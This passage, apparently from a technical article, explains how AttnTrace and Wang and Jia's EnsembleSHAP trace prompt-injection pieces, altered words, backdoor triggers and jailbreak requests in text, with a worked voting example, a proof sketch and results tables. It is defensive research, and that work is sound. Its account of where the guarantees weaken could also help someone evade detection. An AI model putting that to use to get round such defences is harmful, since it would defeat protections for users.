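Splitting an attack into four pieces worked somewhat better against AttnTrace. When AttnTrace returned five passages, it found 77% to 87% of the pieces, depending on the data set. When it returned ten, it found 88% to 98%, but more than half of the returned passages were harmless. An investigator who can read ten passages may accept that, but an automatic filter that removed all ten would delete a lot of legitimate text.

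### A guarantee based on voting

EnsembleSHAP, from Wang and Jia, offers a guarantee that covers informed attackers too, but only for models that classify a text by voting over randomly masked copies of it. Such a model makes many copies, keeps a random subset of k words in each and masks the rest. An ordinary classifier labels every copy, and the model outputs the most common label. An attacker who changes a few words alters only the copies that keep at least one of them.

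EnsembleSHAP explains the result using the same votes. Each copy that votes for the winning label divides its vote equally among its k visible words:

αᵢ = (1/k) · P(the copy contains word i and votes for the winning label).

The scores add up to the winning label's share of the vote, which is the local accuracy property in this setting. For a text with d words, αᵢ also equals 1/d times the winning label's share among copies that contain word i. This is the RISE score divided by d, with votes in place of the model's output. As with RISE, the scores can be positive for words that have no effect, but Wang and Jia proved that they rank words in the same order as the Shapley values of the vote share.

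Take a text with four words, A, B, C and D, and copies that each show two of them. The attacker changes word A:

| Visible words | AB | AC | AD | BC | BD | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote before | Negative | Negative | Negative | Negative | Positive | Negative |
| Vote after | Positive | Positive | Positive | Negative | Positive | Negative |

"Positive" now wins by four votes to two. Each vote is worth 1/6, split equally between its two words, so each word receives 1/12. Word A scores 3/12, B and D score 2/12 each, and C scores 1/12. The scores add up to 8/12, which matches the four votes out of six.

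The altered word had to rank first in this example. "Positive" started with one vote and needed four to win, while changing one word affects only three copies. The attacker therefore had to make all three vote positive, which gave the altered word three positive votes. Any other word shares only one copy with it and had at most one positive vote before the change, so it can't have more than two.

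The general proof compares the same two quantities. Let Δ be the original label's lead over its rival as a share of the vote. To overturn the result, the attacker must switch at least Δ/2 of the copies to the rival. Each of these copies contains an altered word, so the altered words' scores for the rival must rise by at least Δ/(2k) in total. An unaltered word can gain only from copies that it shares with an altered word. Wang and Jia use these limits to calculate the minimum number of altered words among the top e, whatever replacements the attacker chooses.

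The guarantee assumes that the attacker changes at most T words and that the change overturns the vote. It is stronger when T is small, the original vote was decisive and each copy shows few words, but showing few words makes classification harder. On film-review sentences of about 21 words, each copy showed about four words, and the vote was right on 79% of unaltered sentences.

The calculation also uses the votes on the original text, so a defender can measure the guarantee on sample texts in advance but can't calculate it for a message that arrives already altered. Because the model samples copies instead of trying every subset, the guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level, which was 99% by default in the tests on text.

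The method also works on images, with square patches in place of words. Wang and Jia reported the top 5% of patches and calculated what share of the altered ones must be among them:

| Data | Accuracy on unaltered images | One altered patch | Up to five altered patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 90% | 64% |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 94% | 96% | 84% |
| ImageNet-100 | 70% | 86% | 63% |

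Calculating the scores adds only 0.02 to 0.03 seconds per text because the votes already exist. The voting takes much more computation, usually 1,000 runs of the classifier for each text, or 10,000 for the guarantees. Estimating Shapley values for the whole voting model could take a million runs.

When an attack changes many words, the scores can identify the words that drive the decision but miss most of the changes. On long film reviews, a word-replacement attack altered about 14 words on average. Deleting the top-ranked 10% of words changed the label of 98% of the attacked reviews, but the attacker had altered only 34% of the ten highest-ranked words. Results were better for a backdoor trigger inserted three times. The top ten words included 93% of the inserted triggers, compared with 61% for Shapley values computed on the underlying classifier.

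Wang and Jia also applied the scores to a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a language model's safety training. The defence makes copies of a prompt with random words removed, and rejects the prompt if more than 10% of the copies count as harmful. For three kinds of jailbreak, between 38% and 66% of the ten top-ranked words belonged to the harmful request inside the prompt. The proof doesn't directly cover this use, because it assumes that the defence outputs the most common label.
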